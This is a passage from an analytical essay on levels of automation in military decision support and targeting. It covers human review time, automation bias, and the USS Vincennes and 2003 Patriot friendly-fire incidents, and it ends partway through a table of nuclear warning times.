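# Levels of autonomy in military decision support and the pace of human decisions

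## Recommendation, action and the time left for a decision

Military decision support systems are computer programs that gather or analyse information and offer assessments or recommendations, while formally leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces have used them for decades. An older kind calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed using a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer kinds use machine learning, in which software extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They can identify possible targets in satellite images, rank them and propose ways of attacking them. An autonomous weapon system goes further than decision support because, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human action.

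International debate has mostly concerned autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that this focus has drawn attention away from decision support software, which may have more influence on how armed forces use force. They keep the customary word "support" but caution that such software can also reduce people's role in a decision.

Commanders who use the software insist that people remain in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in a March 2026 post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote in *Beyond Targeting*. Cooper added that AI tools can cut processes that take hours or even days to seconds. The two statements are hard to reconcile if those seconds include the time a person has to check the machine's work. Bloomberg reporter Katrina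 Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarises, thinks they do. In her view, the process leading to the commander's final decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

### One strike through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Military manuals divide it in different ways. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several of these versions into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the attack. In an invented example of how the work divides, an enemy rocket launcher stands under trees at the edge of a wood, some way behind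 the front.

People carry out almost all of the first phase. For example, a commander decides that the next aim is to stop the enemy's long-range rocket fire. Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI support for decisions at this level is still more an aspiration than a practice, though computer wargames may influence the choice indirectly.

Software does the most work in the second phase. Satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted radio signals come in faster than analysts can go through them, so a program searches the pictures and marks shapes that resemble launchers. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has practised this step in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. For one of them, ExecutiveGov reported, software searched 7,000 kilometres of satellite imagery across four states. In another test, an officer of the corps told Air & Space Forces Magazine, algorithms narrowed down the data and showed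 analysts where to look. In the invented strike, an analyst looks at the marked spot and judges whether it shows a launcher, a decoy or a farm lorry. Other programs can place the launcher on a ranked list, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and suggest a munition. They can also assemble courses of action, which are complete options for the commander that state which units do what, when and with which weapons. An officer compares these options and chooses one.

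In the third phase the order has to reach a unit that can fire. Without software, staff do this by hand, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour* lists the stages: collecting the data, processing it, seeking permission, matching munitions to the target, and granting permission. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps and a group of technology companies used the Scarlet Dragon exercises to develop a replacement, the Maven Smart System. At a 2024 conference covered by MeriTalk (2024), General John Cogbill explained that the system takes in data, uses machine learning to identify potential targets, and passes them digitally to a "shooter", the unit with the weapon. C4ISRNET reported that this handover now takes under a minute. A person still has to approve the attack on the launcher, and that approval is the last chance to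 ask whether the launcher has moved or a family has stopped beside it.

In the fourth phase, after the rockets land, software can compare before-and-after images to estimate the damage. An analyst checks the estimate, and the commander decides whether to strike again. In practice the phases overlap, and if the launcher drives off during the third phase, the staff return to the second.

The approval comes late in this chain. As Blanchard and Bruun point out, a program that ranks targets influences which ones its users see and where they direct their attention. The officer who approves the strike chooses among the launchers that the software found and described.

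### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers had a vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers long before machine learning was used in combat. It came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how an operator on the surface could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms when a computer did part of the work. The study's scale has ten levels. The table paraphrases the shortened form that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it in 2000, and adds a column for what is left to the person.

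| Level | What the computer does | What remains to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing among all of them, and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few, and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking or leaving it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
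| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Vetoing before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | Reading whatever report arrives |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

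A level of automation is how much of one function the machine performs, from none to acting without telling anyone. Designers call level 5 management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. They call level 6 management by exception, in which the machine proceeds after a set time unless someone vetoes it. The difference matters a great deal in war. If operators do nothing because they are distracted, confused or asleep, a strike goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. Researchers have compared the two in experiments on redirecting missiles in flight.

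The scale became far more popular than its makers intended, and Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken its level descriptions more seriously than expected. One weakness of the scale is that it gives a single number to a system that may do several different jobs. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore rate four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting.

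*Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Automation*, by Prével and Lo Bue, two psychologists at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, cites experiments on these functions. In one, on acquiring information, volunteers piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for hidden military targets such as tanks. They found more targets when the system marked each one it detected with a reticle. In a command-and-control task, a program that recommended which friendly units should engage which enemies made decisions more accurate on the trials where its advice was reliable.

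An example of the second function, analysis, shows why the four functions need separate ratings. In a simulated naval air defence task, volunteers had to protect a ship while watching aircraft on a screen. A program continuously assessed the threat from each aircraft and made its symbol more or less conspicuous to match. The volunteers responded faster to threatening aircraft with the program than without it. Such a display is highly automated in analysis, because it makes assessments without a person requesting or approving them. It is only at level 1 in action, because it cannot launch anything. A landmine has the opposite profile, since its action is fully automatic but its analysis consists only of registering a weight or a tremor.

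A low autonomy rating for action can mislead. If a ship's program wrongly dims the symbol of an attacking aircraft, the operator keeps full authority to fire but may not look at the aircraft until it is too late to fire.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Military writers use simpler terms for the person's role. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot act until a person approves, which covers the table's first five levels. A human is on the loop when the machine acts unless a person stops it, as at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the human is out of the loop because no one can intervene before the machine acts, even if it reports the action a second later.

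Decision support keeps a person in the loop by definition. Autonomous weapons can be on the loop, where an operator supervises and can override the weapon, or out of the loop. They don't need AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines. Governments word their legal definitions of autonomous weapons differently, but most of those definitions fit a contrast that Blanchard and Bruun draw with decision support. An autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made beforehand, such as to attack any vehicle of a certain type within a certain area, and the machine selects the specific vehicle, whereas with decision support a person makes the specific decision.

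If a sensor mistakes a civilian for a combatant, an autonomous weapon attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. A decision support system displays the false label, and the civilian is harmed only if someone believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safety with advisory software depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. This condition is hard to meet because users need a second source of information, the authority to reject the output, and time.

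One system can move between the categories. The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Both modes use the same radar, missiles and crew. Blanchard and Bruun infer that the label should depend on how a force configures and commands the system on a given day. A reader would learn little from the name "decision support" without knowing the mode setting.

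Many governments and campaigners call for meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, and be able to influence, a use of force for which they are accountable. An officer who presses "approve" without knowing what data the software used does not meet this standard, even if they are at the right point in the loop.

### Trusting advice too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Prével and Lo Bue divide it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the software labels a farm lorry as a launcher and the officer approves the strike. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software did not flag it, such as a second launcher a kilometre away. Reviewing a list of recommendations can catch only errors of commission, because whatever the software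 did not flag is not on the list.

Researchers long associated automation bias with people doing several tasks at once, such as pilots in flight simulators. Prével and Lo Bue report that it also appears when people have a single task, and cite omission errors by mammogram readers who had computer assistance. A heavy workload therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and giving an officer fewer duties may not remove the bias.

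The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. It can be just as deadly, because an air defence operator who dismisses a correct warning can lose the ship.

Organisations can also misjudge what AI can do. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that this may lead them into hasty or under-resourced decisions, especially in extreme situations, when they tolerate more risk. A headquarters that halves its team of analysts because the software seems good affects the quality of every later review, whatever the remaining analysts think of the software.

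### Why armed forces automate, and who sets the clock

Armed forces give four reasons for handing over parts of a decision to machines. The first is that there is too much data. More than 179 feeds flow into the Maven Smart System, according to Manson, and Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list information overload among ten problems that networked warfare creates for human supervisors in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The second is that there is too little time, either because a missile is on its way or because commanders believe that the side that decides faster wins. The third is that there are too few staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, did with a team of 20 what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The fourth is that jamming or distance can cut radio links, leaving a remote weapon either useless or on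 its own. The first three reasons support advisory software as much as autonomous weapons, but the fourth supports autonomy in the weapon itself, because an operator who cannot send it an order cannot act on advice.

Time for a decision can be short for two reasons. An imposed deadline is a time limit set by an opponent's attack. If a missile is 60 kilometres away and covers one kilometre a second, the defenders have a minute, and their headquarters cannot extend it. A chosen tempo is a pace of decisions set by one's own side, such as a number of targets to strike per day. A commander who wants 200 strikes a day can ask for 100 instead, but will lose momentum.

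Some cases fall between an imposed deadline and a chosen tempo. The enemy may move the launcher at the edge of the wood in ten minutes, but if it is not about to fire, the attacker can let it go and look for it again tomorrow. Whether the deadline is imposed or the tempo is chosen affects what counts as a good reason for a short review. Waiting under an imposed deadline can lead to the deaths of people the defence exists to protect, whereas an unreviewed target can usually stay on the list if the attacker chose the tempo.

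### The arithmetic of review

How long a person has for each recommendation follows from three numbers:

time per item = reviewers × working time ÷ items

In the 18th Airborne Corps, the ultimate goal for Maven was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, Army Times reported from CSET's study. A team of 20 that did nothing but review would have 1,200 minutes of working time in that hour, or 72 seconds per decision. A staff of 2,000 would have two hours for each. The calculation is rough, because many tactical decisions are not strikes and no team spends the whole hour reviewing, but it shows the scale of the change.

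A second formula gives the number of mistakes that get through:

wrong approvals = items × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

In an invented case, software issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 percent are wrong. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors when they have ten minutes for each recommendation and 20 percent when they have twenty seconds. For simplicity, they are assumed to approve every correct recommendation.

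| | Ten minutes each | Twenty seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-hours needed | 167 | 5.6 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong approvals | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong approvals as a share of all approvals | 2.2% | 8.2% |

One person can finish the quick review in a morning and part of an afternoon, while the slow review takes 17 people a ten-hour shift. However, the quick review only reduces the share of wrong targets from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. Better software could compensate for the shorter review, but its error rate would have to fall to 2.5 percent for the quick review to miss only 20 mistakes. That figure assumes reviewers stay as alert when errors become rare.

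As the tempo rises, wrong approvals increase faster than the number of recommendations, because there are more errors to catch and a fixed staff has less time to catch each one. If the 17 reviewers keep their ten-hour shift while the software's output grows from 1,000 recommendations to 30,000, their time per item drops from ten minutes to about twenty seconds. Wrong approvals rise from 20 to 2,400, a 120-fold increase for thirty times the output.

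Reviewers can also reject correct recommendations. If they reject 5 percent of the 900 correct ones in the hypothetical case, 45 are lost. Such errors may mean a day's delay when the recommendations concern a list of warehouses, but may lead to the loss of the ship when they are warnings of incoming missiles. A review suited to the warehouse list would therefore be reckless for missile warnings.

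The least certain figure is the share of errors that reviewers miss, which only experiments or records of real operations can supply. It depends on what reviewers can see as well as how much time they have. A reviewer who sees the same blurred picture as the software, already labelled "launcher", may do no better in ten minutes than in twenty seconds, while one with a fresh drone video of the wood might need only a glance to catch the error.

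## Air defence: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air defence crews worked with automatic weapons long before headquarters had machine learning, because an incoming missile may leave them only a minute to respond. The United States has two large air defence systems. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and Patriot does much the same for the Army from vehicles on the ground. Both have shot down aircraft that posed no threat. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Their data about the aircraft was largely correct, but they misreported it to one another. In 2003 Patriot crews acted on wrong data and killed two British airmen and an American.

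### What a crew can do in each mode

The table summarises the comparison of the two systems' modes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a rule that the crew switches on in the computer.

| The computer's part | Aegis | Patriot | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects in the air | Manual identification | Manual identification | Label each object from its position, speed, transponder reply and electronic emissions, then decide whether to fire |
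| Also labels them friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrines | Automatic identification | Check the labels, then decide whether to fire |
| Also picks out the threats | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement | Fire or hold fire |
| Also fires | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement | Halt the engagement |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is thus a form of management by consent, and its automatic mode is a form of management by exception. Operators can also abort a missile in flight or put the launchers on standby, which prevents a launch in either mode.

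John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls its automatic setting "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He objects that operators can stop an engagement but have few ways to influence the logic that leads to it. A contractor's engineer told him that this logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly jets also fly and mistaken identity is far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for people to control directly.

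### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

The fullest account of the Vincennes case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his team compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's computers. The Navy was investigating itself, and Iran supplied neither the flight recorder nor the wreckage, but on several points the tapes contradict testimony that would have helped the Navy's case.

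On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, one of which had fired on the cruiser's helicopter. The cruiser's crew had never been in combat before. They knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and that intelligence officers expected an attack around the 4 July holiday. They also had reason to expect a military aircraft, because US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio in the previous month, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners.

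Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. In the table, distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes, and altitudes come from the ship's system.

| Time | Distance and altitude | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | The radar detects the aircraft. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable. |
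| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | The ship sends its first warning, on a military distress frequency. |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | The supervisor reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14. Another operator puts "F-14" on the large display. One of the ship's two main guns jams. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The captain, Will Rogers, proposes to fire at 20 miles. His superior agrees but tells him to warn the aircraft first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises a hand in acknowledgement. |
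| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Rogers holds his fire. More warnings go unanswered. |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | An operator begins calling out ranges, then a falling altitude. Rogers decides to fire. |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | Two missiles leave the ship. They hit the airliner at 13,500 ft, eight miles away. |

People carried out the launch. The missile supervisor confirmed the order aloud with the air warfare coordinator and pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key.

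Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, who reviewed the investigation, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. For most of the remaining time Rogers was busy with the gunboats, and a sharp turn to bring the working gun to bear had thrown books and equipment across the control room. Holding fire at 20 miles gained him time, since an aircraft flying at 380 knots takes about 95 seconds to cover ten nautical miles, long enough for someone to read its altitude off a console.

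### What the ship recorded and what the crew reported

| | Ship's recorded data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing all the way to 13,500 ft | Descending, to 7,800 ft |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and increasing |

A transponder is a radio device that replies to a query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. The false military code was probably a real signal from another aircraft that the supervisor attributed to the airliner. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area from which a separate instrument received replies did not move with it. For almost 90 seconds, that instrument was still set to receive replies from near the airport,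 where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent one. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried such signals further than normal. The crew did not invent the code, because one of the ship's instruments displayed it, although the main computer never attached it to the airliner.

The altitude error has no such explanation. The petty officer who called out the descent had a display showing a climb. Fogarty thought he might have confused range with altitude, since the range was falling as the altitude rose. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced that an F-14 is attacking unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. The crew's later recollections added to the confusion. Several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

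The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them", he said of the men who had told him. In this case, time pressure led people to rely on one another. Their account also went up the chain of command. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor, when it had been climbing inside it.

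The Vincennes incident is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave the crew evidence but no advice that they could reject. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation does not support the common description of the incident as a case in which the machine was right and the people ignored it. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft", but the label in the first minute was "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew themselves later entered the label F-14. The radar could not show an aircraft's size. Code 6760 fitted an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use every transponder mode. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The evidence it supplied included a steady climb, which made an attack less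 likely.

The reviewing officers disagreed about whether reporting the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. All three still considered the decision to fire reasonable given what Rogers had been told.

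The aircraft's silence was weaker evidence than it seemed. The ship sent many of its warnings on a military frequency, and Fogarty found that the others did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. He also judged that the pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian distress channel. Two crew members on the frigate Sides, eighteen miles away, had taken the aircraft for a regular passenger flight. Their captain had judged it no threat, though he had less to fear because it was not heading for his ship.

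Rogers could not slow the approaching aircraft, which limited his time to decide, but his ship's position, close to the airport and in the middle of a gunfight, was partly a matter of choice. ADST, an American organisation that collects diplomats' recollections, places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters, pursuing the gunboats, in *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). The ship's crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters. A captain who stayed further out would have had more time to identify aircraft taking off from the airport.

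### What the Navy learned about stress

Fogarty recommended research into how stress affects crews on such ships, and in 1990 the Navy began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In one of its studies, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996), George Kaempf, Gary Klein and colleagues examined how Aegis officers had handled a series of incidents. The officers put most of their effort into working out what was happening and seldom compared several possible responses. They matched the situation to a familiar pattern, or built a story that connected the evidence, and the response usually followed from that. Aboard Vincennes, the story was that an F-14 was attacking in support of the gunboats. Once the officers accepted it, they needed something to make them doubt it, and a better list of options would not have helped them much.

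In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to change how they worked as stress rose, partly by passing on information before anyone asked for it. In simulated engagements, the trained teams did better than they had before and better than a control group. However, volunteered information only helps if it is right. The petty officer on Vincennes used every gap on the voice circuit to warn his superiors, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending.

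Display design could reduce some of the workload on operators. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe a later Navy display that listed a ship defence team's completed, current and upcoming tasks. Operators had less raw data to search through and could give more attention to supervising the engagement. On Vincennes, the large screens the captain watched could not show altitude. To see it, he would have had to look at a smaller read-out, which he normally left to operators better trained to use it.

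### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the error to very broad classification criteria, which were based on missiles available worldwide rather than on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's transponder did not answer the battery's encrypted query, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. The battery could not use a simpler type of query because nobody had loaded the codes for it.

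The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and they had practised recognising generic threats but had done little work on false alarms. They fired, and both airmen died. The British board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the aircraft had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting would have exposed the crew to it.

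The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The word did not refer to automatic fire. The board described a crew that decided to fire and launched the missile, which is consistent with a remark by Kahn and colleagues that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed a false identification in semi-automatic mode. A US inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

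Two days after the Tornado's loss, the radar of another Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. This time a person made a false identification too, as the pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, the crew were nominally on the loop but were not supervising the system. This account is doubtful, because neither Central Command's statement at the time nor the Pentagon's later review mentions it.

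The third incident took place on 2 April near Karbala. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had left Patriot's software in automatic mode but had put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before any launch. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but with the software in automatic mode, only the standby setting was preventing a launch. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

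Central Command instead found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Hornet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Hawley, who led the Army's later study of its Patriot crews, doubts that they ever knew the Hornet was there. In both versions, several people made the same error because they relied on the same false track. Adding a second or third reviewer gives little protection when everyone sees the same information.

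An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The officer had either not known or forgotten which mode the batteries were in, and the crews had been trained to trust the system.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. The system performed well in its main task, stopping ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to unreliable transponder equipment, poor data sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war.

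Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That failure rate would look excellent in a test, but the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the system's 11 engagements. When real targets are very rare, false alarms can be a large share of all alarms even if the false alarm rate is tiny. A crew with good reason to trust the software in general should therefore still have been suspicious of any particular alarm. The calculation is rough, because batteries may have observed each flight many times and the Hornet's loss began with a false track with no real object behind it.

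The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley agrees with the aim but thinks the job is much harder than it sounds. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and a long run of successes makes checking seem pointless. When an alarm comes, an operator who has only been monitoring must first work out what is going on, and may have lost the skill to take over. More automation tends to require more expertise, because it leaves the operator only the cases that the software handles badly.

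Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, but the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the first Gulf War. An officer who investigated the 2003 incidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. The Tornado case supports his conclusion, because a person made the final decision but the crew's training, equipment and view of the airspace gave them little reason to decide differently from the software.

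### Does organisation explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues consider Patriot and the Vincennes's Aegis system very similar in function, and attribute their different failures largely to the services that run them. They argue that the Army built in a bias towards the machine. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, its training relied on rote drills, and success in 1991 had encouraged trust in the system. In their view, the Navy built in a bias towards people by assigning several qualified sailors to each air engagement and teaching them that the equipment could fail.

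The evidence for the claim about the Army is strong, since British investigators, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all found that the Army had taught crews to trust the software. The evidence about the Navy is weaker. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. Sailors following the manual would also assume that an aircraft was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct transponder reply, so a doctrine centred on human judgment can produce the same result as an automatic mode with broad criteria.

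The two systems also differ more than the argument implies. An Aegis crew can switch individual identification rules on and off, while Hawley found few such choices in Patriot's automatic mode. *Machine Failing* (2024), which covers both cases, offers a rival explanation based on how armed forces buy and develop software. Several details support it. Vincennes's large display did not show altitude, and one of its instruments kept picking up signals from near the airport after the aircraft had left. Patriot used logic from a system built for nuclear war. These were design faults, although better training might have helped crews work around them.

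The way Rogers had organised air defence on Vincennes did matter, though it had little to do with how far the Navy trusted computers. He had moved much of the responsibility from the usual coordinator to a trusted officer beside him, who also had to handle radio reports on both the air and the sea battle. A less experienced officer took the coordinator's post. Crist concluded that the change removed a double check on the information reaching the captain.

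Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches can lead to mistakes. Nobody can say which leads to fewer, because there have been so few incidents and there is no count of the harmless aircraft that each service correctly left alone. Organisation seems to influence which mistakes a crew is prone to. Switching approaches might not have saved Iran Air 655, because an automatic mode would have used a label that people had already set to F-14.

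### Air defence since 2003

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the airliner's loss, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators. The changes to Patriot were more mixed. After the Hornet's loss, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so in Hawley's view the order made Patriot unusable in combat. No more missiles came, and the restriction harmed no one. The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications and added further oversight of decisions to fire. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the planned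 scenario.

The Navy has also made the Army's kind of error. In December 2024, one of its ships shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The ship was USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as Vincennes. Both airmen ejected safely.

Faster weapons are shortening the time for review. Cowen and Williams, who write about hypersonic missiles, would keep management by consent wherever possible, except when almost no time is left, because having to approve each action keeps operators engaged. They also want automation to show when it is compensating for a problem, because otherwise it can seem to work normally until it suddenly fails.

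Cheap drones are slower than missiles, but an attacker can send many at once. If 50 drones arrive over ten minutes, a single operator has 12 seconds for each. The Pentagon set up a joint task force in August 2025 to coordinate its defences against small drones. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts a high level of automation against mass missile attacks, because operators who insist on approving every shot could be overwhelmed. The same reasoning applies to large groups of drones, although over a city or a busy airport friendly aircraft would again far outnumber hostile ones.

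The largest missile defence plan raises the same problem at higher speed. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space able to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. That phase lasts a few minutes, and part of it passes before sensors have confirmed a launch. In the 1980s, during an earlier plan for such a shield, Congress barred federal agencies from funding command systems that could fire on missiles in this phase without "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". In Hawley's experience, such a requirement can mean little in practice, because developers and commanders considered "positive human control" satisfied if someone was at the console.

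## Nuclear attack warning

Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defense secretary, estimated that an American president would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to answer a Soviet nuclear strike, compared with the less than four minutes the captain of USS Vincennes had to decide whether to fire. The estimate is from Gates's memoir, excerpted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The attacker's missiles impose the president's deadline, and nobody can call back a missile launched by mistake.

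### Where the thirty minutes go

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and a missile from a submarine takes less, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated a series of false alarms. Early-warning satellites detect the infrared light of a burning rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars track the missile once it rises above their horizon. The Soviet and Russian figures in the table come from *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), and the American ones come from the National Security Archive.

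| Attack | Sensor | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles against the US | Satellites, from the 1970s | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Intercontinental missiles against the US | Radars, from the early 1960s | About 15 minutes |
| Submarine missiles fired near the US coast | Radars, from the late 1960s | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Intercontinental missiles against the Soviet Union | Radars, 1983 | Up to 15 minutes |
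| Submarine missiles from the Atlantic against Moscow | Radars, 1995 | Under 10 minutes |
| Submarine missiles from the Pacific against Moscow | None, 1995 | None |

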